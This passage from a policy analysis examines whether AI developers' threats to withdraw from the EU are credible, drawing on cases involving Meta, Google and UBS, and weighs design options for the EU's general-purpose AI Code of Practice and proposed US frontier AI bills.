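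The later steps make leaving look even worse. If half the EU sales were under contracts with a year to run, the developer would have to either pay those customers damages or keep serving them, which would keep it subject to its duties under the AI Act. Other signatories sell comparable models, and a business that has rebuilt its software around a rival's model may not come back. If the developer returned after a year, having permanently lost 30% of its customers, it would be €1.2bn a year worse off than if it had stayed. It would also remain liable for breaches from before it left.

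### What would change the answer

A rule that forced a design change worldwide could make the same threat believable. The developer earns €16bn a year outside the EU at the same margin. If complying with an EU rule meant changing the model for everyone, and the change cost the developer a quarter of its profit outside the EU, staying would cost as much as leaving. A ban on a large class of training data might have this effect, since few companies would train a separate model for Europe. Nothing in Article 55 would cost the developer nearly that much.

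A threat to leave is also more credible from a developer with small EU sales than from a market leader. The cost of testing a model hardly depends on how many Europeans use it, so a developer facing the same €66m bill would gain by leaving if its EU sales were below about €132m. A late entrant or a Chinese developer with few European customers could be in this position.

The third exception is a shortage of computing power. If the developer had more customers than it could serve, it could use the chips freed by leaving Europe to serve customers elsewhere. Reselling half that capacity at the same margin would cut its yearly loss from €4bn to €2bn, and reselling all of it would remove the loss, at least until the shortage ended. A regulator should ask the developer whether it has such a shortage, because annual accounts won't show it.

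### Threats from technology companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the draft AI Act and would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI could hardly have calculated the cost of complying before the text was final, and it had rivals ready to serve its customers. It signed the Code two years later. The final Act was less strict on general-purpose models than OpenAI had feared, but France, Germany and Italy had also pushed for that, so Altman's remark can't be given much credit.

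In February 2022, Meta told investors in its annual report that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it lost every legal way to send Europeans' data to the United States. The EU's top court had struck down the Privacy Shield data-transfer framework in 2020 because American surveillance law fell short of EU standards (Centre for Future Generations, *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026*, 2026). Within days of the warning, Meta said publicly that it was not threatening to leave.

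Securities law requires such warnings, so the passage was weak evidence of a plan. Europe brought in about a quarter of Meta's revenue, but staying could have been very expensive because Meta would have had to divide a network whose users talk to each other across the Atlantic. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2bn and ordered it to stop the transfers. Two months later, before the order took effect, the EU adopted a replacement for Privacy Shield. The EU had reasons besides Meta's warning to do so, since thousands of companies relied on the same kind of transfer. An EU court upheld the new arrangement in September 2025, but the problem could return because, as Centre for Future Generations points out, the judges considered only the facts as of July 2023.

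Google did get something for its threat in Australia. In January 2021 it told a Senate committee that it would have to withdraw its search engine if parliament passed, unchanged, a draft law that would let an arbitrator set what it paid news publishers. Google had more than 90% of Australian searches and billions of dollars in local sales, so leaving would have been very expensive, but it had reason to fear that other countries would copy the law. Microsoft publicly offered Bing as a replacement. Google then signed deals with large publishers, and parliament amended the bill so that the treasurer had to consider such deals before applying the law to a platform. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week during the same dispute, then restored it after winning these amendments.

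Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there since that August. Canadian officials had estimated that the law would cost Meta about C$62m a year and Google about C$172m. Google also threatened to remove news but settled in November 2023 for C$100m a year, adjusted for inflation. The regulator later exempted it from compulsory bargaining.

The procedure explains the difference fairly well. Meta gave up a small part of what people saw in their feeds and kept its Canadian advertising business. It avoided the payments and warned other countries. News matters much more to a search engine, because people who can't find it may switch to another search engine. Canada could also have learned from Facebook's week without news in Australia that Meta was willing to remove news. Meta only threatened to remove a feature, so anyone who had calculated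 its loss from leaving Canada altogether would have wrongly dismissed the threat.

### UBS and the Swiss capital rules

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, has a better case than any of these companies because it could move its headquarters and keep most of its customers. Since Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss government has wanted UBS to hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries. According to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026), the bank now has to back them with about 45% of the safest kind of equity. It may cover another 17% with AT1 bonds, whose holders can lose their money in a crisis. The government had asked for 100% equity.

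UBS took a harder line as it lost votes. On 21 September 2026, *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (Swissinfo, 2026) reported that chief executive Sergio Ermotti found a compromise with some AT1 bonds "bearable". On 23 September the upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90% equity (*UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, trend.at, 2026). On 24 September, *UBS considers an exit from Switzerland* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that the bank's leaders had revived talks about combining with a foreign bank. In late October Ermotti told analysts that UBS was assessing its ability to compete from Switzerland and that "a passport is not enough nowadays" (*UBS boss Ermotti makes clearest Swiss exit threat*, Swissinfo).

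The lower house's economic committee backed 90% on 24 November by 13 votes to 12, with the minority preferring 80%. The full house was due to take up the bill in December, and no vote had been reported by early that month. If it agrees with the upper house, parliament will have finished its work on the bill. Otherwise, Bilanz expects the two houses to settle their differences in spring 2027. Swiss voters could make the final decision in a referendum.

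The government's plan would require about $16bn of extra capital. If each dollar of equity costs UBS six cents a year more than the funding it replaces, the plan would cost the bank roughly $1bn a year, enough for it to seriously consider moving. But a new home regulator would have its own capital rules, Switzerland would still supervise whatever UBS left behind, and Ermotti called the bank's Swiss roots "a big advantage". The threat is plausible, but it has also been useful in bargaining. The bank employees' association has warned that a move could eliminate up to 12,000 jobs and asked lawmakers to compromise.

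An AI developer can't copy this move, because the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company that moved its headquarters from Paris to San Francisco would still be covered if it kept offering its models in the EU.

### Delayed launches and missing features

Companies hold back individual products far more often than they leave a market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% were released later than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

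The study counts 68 cases across the two markets and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, usually data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay. However, that finding covers only ten months in which the Act's duties for these models applied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) notes the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

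Most of the recent cases below concern features, and several come from before the Act's duties began.

| Product | Reason given | How long Europe waited |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI chatbot, in the EU from March 2025 | Data protection | About 18 months |
| Google's AI Overviews, in some EU countries from March 2025 | EU digital rules | About nine months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, in the EU from spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms | About five months |
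| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | "Unpredictable" regulation, as Meta had said of an earlier model | No EU release date |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods, September 2025 | The Digital Markets Act | About three months |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US export controls | Under three weeks, and not only in Europe |

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* attributes the first two delays and the Llama 4 case to regulation. Llama 4 is the clearest recent example of a leading developer withholding a model from Europe. GovAI found no public model that any of the four companies had delayed or withheld there in the first five months of 2026.

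On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the two models, and the company disabled them for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check its users' nationality. It had restored global access by early July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). European law had nothing to do with the suspension. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation is.

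A threat to delay is much easier to believe than a threat to leave. If the invented developer held Model C back from Europe for three months and lost 10% of its EU sales in that time, it would give up €100m of profit. Holding back one feature worth 1% of sales for the same period would cost only €10m. A developer short of computing power might lose nothing, since it couldn't have served everyone at launch.

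Regulators should check a company's stated reason for delaying a launch. CEPA reports that many European policymakers think American companies delay launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Taylor Wessing (2024) found that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI blamed the AI Act and Meta blamed data protection law. Regulators can look at where else the company held the product back. Britain has data protection rules much like the EU's but no AI Act, so a product that is late in both places is probably not late because of the AI Act. They can also ask what work remains before launch. A company with a real compliance problem should be able to describe it and give a date.

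Even delays made in good faith matter. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, although software developers could use it from the start. John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, says in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) that governments should take such delays into account when designing and applying AI rules. That seems right, but a delay of weeks matters less than losing a market leader.

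### What a withdrawal does to safety

When a developer stops offering a model in Europe, the AI Office loses most of its ways to learn about that model. The company doesn't have to provide documentation or incident reports for a model it has never put on the EU market. The Office also couldn't order such a model off the market, though if the model is dangerous, the Office may have wanted it kept out of the EU anyway.

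A model withdrawn from the European market could still affect Europeans. A criminal in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a campaign could use it to write propaganda in Polish. People in Europe could also reach it through a VPN. Withdrawal cuts off many ordinary users, who would have got most of the benefit, but does little to stop people who mean harm.

Public weights make this worse, because anyone can copy them. Llama 4's licence denied rights to people and companies based in the EU but allowed Europeans to use products that others, such as American companies, had built on the model.

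The law still applies in that case, but its duties may fall on a company poorly placed to meet them. According to the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that second company counts as the model's provider. It then owes the duties in Articles 53 and 55, although it didn't train the model and may know little about the training data or the tests. The AI Office could enforce those duties against the second company, but it couldn't get information that only the original developer has.

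Before a developer leaves, the Office should ask which products already contain its models, whether it will keep fixing the models' security flaws, and whom to call after an incident. It should also try to keep a voluntary channel open. This preparation takes a few people a few days and is needed only if the threat to leave is credible.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often apply EU rules worldwide because staying in Europe and running one global product is cheaper than the alternatives. Governments worry about nearly the opposite, that strict rules will drive companies away. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable, and the rules must be stricter than elsewhere. The rules must also protect something that can't move away, which is usually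 true of consumers but not of capital. Finally, making a separate version for each market must be impractical or too costly for the company.

Some parts of frontier AI meet the last condition better than others. A company tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, and the result is as valid in Texas as in Europe, so the safety chapter's requirements should tend to spread beyond Europe. A chatbot's features are much easier to vary by market. In every case in the table of delayed launches except Anthropic's, the company found it practical to treat Europe separately.

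Critics doubt that the AI Act will have the influence that the GDPR had. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, as Bradford would expect, but that the AI Act had left only "faint traces". Among the providers it studied, only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. The paper cites a legal commentary that calls the Act's expected influence a "Brussels Mirage", and notes that few other jurisdictions have copied the Act.

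The paper appeared only three months after the duties for general-purpose models began and nine months before anyone could enforce them, and privacy policies are unlikely to show changes in safety testing. Comparing a company's safety tests before and after the Code, or its European and American versions of the same model, would provide better evidence. California and New York have since required safety frameworks too, but leading developers had already written their own, so the similarity doesn't prove that the states followed the EU.

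If a company can meet an EU rule only by changing its product everywhere, it may well adopt the change worldwide, which extends the EU's influence. But leaving can also become more attractive, because the company compares the worldwide cost of the change with its European profit. The invented developer would adopt a single global design if the change cost less than €4bn, but would rather leave if it cost more. The EU can reduce this risk by applying rules with a large design cost only to the European version, though it then gives up the worldwide effect.

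### Hold, delay, amend or exempt

If the procedure shows that a threat is empty, the government should normally keep its rule. Giving way to the invented developer would reward it for not taking a step that would lose it almost €4bn a year, and every other developer would learn that threats work. But if the company means its threat, customers can lose a service, as Canadians lost news on Facebook and Instagram when Canada kept its law. A government that keeps its rule should decide in advance that it can accept the loss, and tell customers which alternatives exist.

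Postponing a rule makes sense when companies don't yet know how to comply. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the newsletter AI Central. The change became law that summer and moved the dates to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*). A delay like this sets a fairly harmless precedent because it applies to everyone and has a public reason. If regulators postponed a rule only because one company threatened to leave, the next company would treat the new date as negotiable too.

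Amending the rule is the right answer when the complaint is correct, whether or not the threat is credible. The Swiss upper house moved from the government's 100% to 90%, well short of what UBS wanted, and debated and voted on the change openly. Australia's amendments applied on paper to any platform, but they let the treasurer spare companies that had already signed deals. A threat may draw attention to a flaw in a law, and a government can fix the flaw while saying plainly that it would have done so anyway. Lowering the Code's demands to keep one developer in is a harder choice, because it would also lower them for the developers that never threatened to leave.

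Exempting one company would set the worst precedent. Canada's settlement with Google at least had a public price and came from a law that provided for exemptions. The AI Act doesn't give the Commission the power to excuse a leading developer from Article 55 in return for a payment or a promise to stay. The AI Office would therefore have to grant an exemption informally, by not sending requests or not opening cases. Rivals would probably notice, and they could make the same threat without revealing what they would lose by leaving.

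## Design the regime so that the most capable developers stay

The hypothetical developer would save €20m a year by leaving the Code and can expect about €15m in added fines, so it will leave unless it also fears at least €5m of damage to its reputation. Those who write or revise a regime can change these figures before any developer threatens to leave. They can make membership cheaper or being outside the regime more expensive, and as a last resort they can remove the option to leave.

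### A credible legal backstop

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) studies a regulator and a polluter who bargain over a voluntary agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail. Roughly, the firm accepts any agreement that costs less than the law's cost multiplied by its chance of passing. Suppose the law would cost €80m a year. A firm that puts the chance at 25% will agree to measures costing up to €20m, and one that puts it at 75% will agree to up to €60m. The working paper behind the article, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that likelier legislation generally brings a larger cut in pollution. With several firms, agreement becomes less likely because each would prefer the others to make the cuts.

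Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they miss the target. If both join the agreement, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100. If neither joins, the tax leaves each with $64. So one firm joins, because it would otherwise earn only $64, and the other stays out, because joining would reduce its earnings from $100 to $96.

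The outsider can free-ride because the regulator taxes both firms or neither. If the regulator taxed only a firm that stayed out, that firm would earn $64 outside and $96 inside, so both would join. The AI Act is closer to this second version, because Article 55 binds each provider of a systemic-risk model, however well the others behave. A threat to legislate if the Code fails would be a weaker incentive to stay, since each developer could rely on its rivals to keep the Code going.

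A backstop raises two costs in the exit condition. Action against developers outside the regime raises the added enforcement cost, and a demanding test for alternative adequate means raises the cost of complying that way. If the AI Office's standards raised the hypothetical developer's cost of alternative compliance from €40m to €46m a year, its saving from leaving would fall to €14m. It expects to pay more than that in added fines, so it would stay.

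The backstop usually fails because firms don't believe in it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out a tax. If so, codes will often appear where a backstop is hardest to get, as with the White House accord. Even a believable threat can produce a bad agreement. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen 1997) cannot rule out agreements that raise firms' costs and leave society worse off.

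### Lighter reporting and safe harbours

Lighter reporting lowers the cost of membership. Suppose the AI Office accepted reports that the invented developer had already prepared for California, saving it €5m a year. The Code would then cost €55m, and leaving would save only €15m, the same as the expected fines. This works well when the reports overlap, but otherwise the regulator loses information it needs.

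A safe harbour protects members from legal liability, so a firm that leaves has more to lose. California came close to offering one. The first version of its SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature removed that protection in stages. To estimate roughly what each version would be worth, suppose the invented developer faces a 1% chance each year of paying €2bn in damages, an expected cost of €20m a year.

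| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a damages case | Value to the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Up to €20m a year |
| Amendments of April 2025 | Certification creates a presumption of due care, which the injured person can rebut | €5m a year, if it defeats a quarter of the claims |
| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Close to nothing |

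The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains the objections to the first version. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued either the company or the developer. Certifiers competing for clients would also have had a reason to lower their standards, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. According to Plural Policy, the bill stalled in committee in May 2025 even after its author had agreed to the weaker presumption.

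The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates no safe harbour and does not require anyone to hire an auditor. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but payment may not depend on the result. Consumer lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards, so the final rule on evidence probably adds little. TechNet, an industry group, criticized a January 2026 version for lacking clear incentives (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026), and that criticism applies even more to the final law.

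The hypothetical developer's €5m gap is about what the April 2025 presumption would have been worth. But the presumption would have rewarded the developer for staying at the expense of people injured by its models, some of whom would have lost good claims. A smaller fine for a signatory that has kept its commitments is a better reward because it takes nothing from victims, though it would be worth only about €1.2m a year to this developer.

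### Signing by chapter

A developer that can sign some chapters and refuse others may stay in the part of the Code that matters most. Suppose the invented developer's €20m saving consists of €14m from the copyright chapter, €5m from the safety chapter and €1m from transparency, and that leaving each chapter costs it €6m in expected fines and lost reputation. If it must accept or reject the whole Code, it leaves, because the €20m saving exceeds the €18m cost. If it can choose, it drops only copyright, because that is the only chapter where leaving saves more than €6m.

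If the cost of leaving rises to €7m per chapter, letting developers sign by chapter does harm. The developer would stay in an indivisible Code, because leaving would cost €21m, but it would still drop copyright if it could sign by chapter. Signing by chapter therefore keeps some firms that would otherwise have left altogether, but it also lets some that would have stayed in the whole Code drop part of it.

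xAI is the only real example, and it chose the safety chapter. That result is easy to defend if the aim is to prevent severe accidents, though a publisher would see it differently. The danger lies in dividing the Code further. The EU's disinformation code let platforms pick individual measures, and they dropped almost a third of them while remaining members. If developers could do the same inside the safety chapter, the first measures to go would probably be the expensive ones, such as outside evaluation.

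### A voice in revising the Code

The AI Office announced the Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Members can use it to argue for cheaper ways of meeting the same commitment. Suppose a revision would raise the invented developer's cost of following the Code from €60m to €70m a year. If the developer persuades the AI Office to accept an equally effective method that brings the cost to €62m, taking part in the Taskforce saves it €8m a year.

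Revisions are also when the Code is most likely to lose members. The European Commission has promised to review the text at least every two years, so by about July 2027, and will invite signatories to sign any updated version. A company that dislikes the new text can decline to sign it, which attracts much less attention than withdrawing. In its answers on signing, the Commission doesn't explain whether such a company would keep the benefits of its old signature. It should settle this before the next revision, for example by letting the old signature lapse after six months.

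The main risk of giving companies a strong voice is capture, meaning that they gradually turn the Code to their own advantage. The little evidence so far is reassuring. When the taskforce discussed the clause on releasing riskier models after competitors have done so, the AI Office interpreted it strictly. But that is a single case, and the companies may have cared more about other clauses. If the Office published who had asked for each change, outsiders could judge the risk for themselves.

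### Notice, public reasons and a final report

A signatory can currently leave the Code in a day without explaining why. A revised Code could require 90 days' notice, a public statement of reasons, and a final risk report on every model still on the market. The report would list unresolved incidents, the measures the company was about to stop, and what would replace them.

The notice period would cost the hypothetical developer a one-time €5m, a quarter of its yearly saving, which is rarely enough to keep a company in the regime. Giving public reasons affects the reputational term, because "our substitute tests the same things" is easier to defend to customers than silence. The larger benefit of the notice period is that it gives the AI Office 90 days to examine the proposed substitute and talk to the remaining signatories before one exit sets off others.

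The best-known notice requirement for withdrawal is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires a departing state to give three months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, held talks with the United States, and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and argued that it owed only one more day of notice. The notice period allowed time to negotiate a settlement but couldn't ensure that the settlement would last.

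Other regimes already have parts of such a rule. FINRA can pursue a broker for two years after it resigns, and recital 104 of the DSA lets the Commission hold an unexplained refusal against a platform. The AI Code could add exit rules at its next revision, when signatories have to sign again anyway. A company that ignored them would be breaking only a voluntary commitment, but the Commission could give it less credit for its time in the Code when setting a fine. Strict exit rules would backfire if they deterred companies from signing, and they do nothing about a signatory that quietly stops meeting its commitments.

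### Penalties for staying out: the British press

Britain tried to push newspapers into joining an approved regulator by making it expensive to stay outside. Before that, in January 2011, Northern & Shell, publisher of the *Daily Express* and *Daily Star*, stopped paying for the industry's self-regulatory body, the Press Complaints Commission, and its titles left the scheme. The commission could no longer rule on complaints about a major newspaper group, and no statutory regulator took over.

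Six months later the phone-hacking scandal destroyed what confidence remained in the commission. Lord Justice Leveson's inquiry recommended an independent regulator, with legal incentives to keep large publishers from staying out. Parliament put the main incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. A publisher that could have joined an approved regulator but hadn't would normally pay the legal costs of someone who sued it, even if the publisher won. A member usually wouldn't have to pay the other side's costs. Courts could make exceptions if arbitration couldn't have settled the dispute or if another order was fairer.

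Section 40 needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister made one. Most national newspapers, including Northern & Shell's, joined a new industry body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which never applied for approval. The only approved regulator, Impress, attracted small publishers but no major national newspaper. The government announced in 2018 that it would repeal the section, and Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024.

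Segerson and Miceli's reasoning explains much of this. Suppose a publisher expected section 40 to cost it £4m a year if it took effect, but saw only a one-in-ten chance of that happening. Avoiding the threat was then worth £400,000 a year to the publisher, and joining would have meant accepting a regulator it disliked. Each year without an order bringing section 40 into force made the chance look smaller.

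The case doesn't show what would have happened if ministers had brought the penalty into force. A weaker penalty took effect in November 2015. It exposed publishers to exemplary damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim, if they were outside an approved regulator and had shown outrageous disregard for someone's rights. The national papers still didn't join an approved regulator. But few could have expected to lose such a case, so their choice is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a rule that applied to routine lawsuits.

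Section 40 was also flawed in principle, because a newspaper could have printed the truth, won in court and still had to pay both sides' lawyers. Publishers used their own newspapers to present the rule as an attack on press freedom. An AI developer would have a similar complaint if it were penalised for leaving the Code while fully complying with Article 55. The EU avoids this problem by fining companies only for breaking the Act. A new regime should do the same, and should have its sanctions in force before its code opens for signature, whereas the EU had to wait a year for its own.

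### Giving the Code general validity

The AI Act contains two powers that might extend the Code to developers that haven't signed. The first, in Article 56(6), lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" within the EU. It does this through an implementing act, a legal measure that a committee of member states votes on. The Act doesn't define "general validity", but the GDPR uses the same words for codes of conduct, and companies still choose whether to adhere to those. So the phrase probably means that any provider could rely on the Code throughout the EU, not that Meta would have to follow it.

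General validity would therefore do little to change the exit condition. It would make membership legally safer, and a court might take the Code more seriously as a benchmark, which could make the other route somewhat more burdensome. If the Commission used Article 56(6) as if it made the Code compulsory, it would invite a lawsuit that it could well lose.

Article 56(9) is more powerful but harder to use. It lets the Commission adopt common rules for meeting Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. If those rules bound every provider, leaving the Code would not reduce a provider's obligations. But the Code was ready in time, and the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate.

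The AI Office must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives, so it could in principle reverse its judgment that the Code is adequate. A mass exit might support that reversal, but a single departure hardly could, because it wouldn't change what the Code covers. The threat of common rules under Article 56(9) also has the flaw in Dawson and Segerson's example, because the rules would apply to signatories that stayed as well as those that left.

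### A strict code for three developers or a weaker one for five

Every measure that makes the Code stricter also makes membership more burdensome and may cause a member to leave. In Dawson and Segerson's example, if the regulator demands a cut to 12 units instead of 16, a firm that joins alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax. It then no longer has a reason to meet the target on behalf of both firms.

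In a hypothetical industry, five developers' models together create 100 units of risk. A strict code would cut each member's risk by 60%, but only three developers would sign it. A weaker code would cut each member's risk by 30%, and all five would sign it. The table shows the total reduction under each code, first if developers who don't sign do nothing and then if a legal backstop makes them cut their risk by 25%.

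| How the risk is spread | Strict code, no backstop | Strict code with backstop | Weaker code, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 20 units each | 36 | 46 | 30 |
| Mostly among the three members (30 each, against 5 for each outsider) | 54 | 56.5 | 30 |
| Mostly among the two outsiders (35 each, against 10 for each member) | 18 | 35.5 | 30 |

Without a backstop, the strict code is better only if its three members create more than half of the risk. With a backstop that cuts the outsiders' risk by 25%, that threshold falls to about 14%. If the backstop cut the outsiders' risk by only 10%, the threshold would be 40%, and the strict code would be the worse choice in the last row.

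A regulator should therefore care more about which developers sign than about how many do. If the two developers outside are well behind the frontier, a strict code probably loses little by their absence. If one of them has the most capable model in the world, the regulator should be willing to accept a considerably less strict code to get it in, unless the backstop already requires most of what the Code would.

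The sums assume that each developer's risk is separate, which is wrong for some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyber-attack can pick the least protected model. If every attacker did that, only the weakest developer's safeguards would matter, so the strict code with a 25% backstop would reduce the risk by 25% and the weaker code would reduce it by 30%. Adding up the developers' risks makes more sense for theft of a developer's own model weights or a failed internal test. So the best design may be a broad minimum for misuse safeguards, with stricter commitments on security and internal testing for developers willing to make them.

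Competition could also shift risk to the two outsiders. If customers moved to them because they were cheaper or faster, and 10 units of risk moved as a result, the strict code's reduction in the first row would fall from 46 to 42.5. That is still more than the weaker code achieves, but a regulator should check market shares a year or so after any exit.

### Whether a developer could opt out of the US bills

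Three proposals in Congress would end voluntary membership at the federal level, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Main obligation | Room to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | Independent audits | None from the audit, but much freedom over safety standards |
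| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Government approval before an advanced model's release | None, except by not releasing the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November | Government evaluators inside the company, and liability for models' unintended actions against others | None |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to co-regulation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version, in which a new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license the organisations that verify them. That version counted theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, which the AI Act's definition arguably doesn't. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the revised bill, a developer could not refuse an audit but would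 presumably have a lot of influence over the criteria the auditor used.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service carried in a press release on 3 December, goes further. Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors at every company. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, Transformer reports, about as long as some developers take to go through two generations of models.

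Under any of these bills, the exit condition would no longer describe a lawful choice, because there would be no "other route" to compare with membership. A developer that didn't want to comply could break the law, stay below the threshold or leave the American market, and leaving would cost most frontier developers far more than leaving Europe. An older Senate proposal also left no other route, because it would have made testing by the Department of Energy compulsory for every developer above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

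State law affects how much the choice of federal bill matters. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. If the final law leaves stronger state laws in place, a weak federal act would add to California's rules, but otherwise it could lower the standard a developer has to meet.

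### What the developers want

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called on the company's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" that would cover only the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also backed SB 813 on the day the governor signed it, and said that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after the recent jump in capabilities. Six days later, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, he supported the audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of that kind.

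In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed a federal framework, so it is a little strong to call the September statement a reversal, as Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) does. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says the blueprint would have made government evaluation compulsory before release. But the evaluator couldn't have blocked a model, and a developer could have gone ahead with the release if the evaluation ran past its deadline. In September OpenAI went further and asked for shared rules on when development should slow or stop.

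Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the same week to give outside evaluators desks, laptops, nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff, and freedom to publish. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that EU law already required much of what Amodei described. Article 55 does require testing and risk reduction, but it does not require developers to host outside evaluators.

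Companies can have good commercial reasons for wanting to be regulated. A developer that pays for safeguards can be undercut by a rival that doesn't, and a law that requires them of both removes that disadvantage. A large developer may also like rules that a smaller one can't afford to follow. Lehane anticipated that suspicion by saying that a federal framework shouldn't entrench incumbents. Public statements can't show which motive matters more. A better test will come if Congress takes up something like the MONITOR Act, because a developer that supports it would be agreeing to let the government stop its next release.

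Meta refused the EU Code but signed the White House accord, so it may object to detailed binding commitments. If so, compulsion is the only one of these designs that would have covered Meta from the start.

### Capture, rigidity and barriers to entry

Capture is more dangerous when a regime is compulsory. If a few developers bend a voluntary code to suit themselves, others can refuse it and prove compliance another way, but they can't refuse a licence that has been captured. A compulsory regime also deprives the regulator of a useful signal, since a careful company's departure from a voluntary code may be the first sign that the text is bad. One partial remedy is to keep the assessors independent of the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.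 But the government would have to be able to hire them, and the AI Office has found hiring difficult.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and that competing verifiers would do better. He has an interest in that answer, but the problem is real, because AI models change a great deal in the time it can take to settle a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

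This is a better argument against putting methods in a statute than against compulsion itself. A law can require every developer to test for dangerous capabilities and let the tests be updated by an agency or through a code. The EU does roughly this, though it creates some of the legal uncertainty that Meta complained about.

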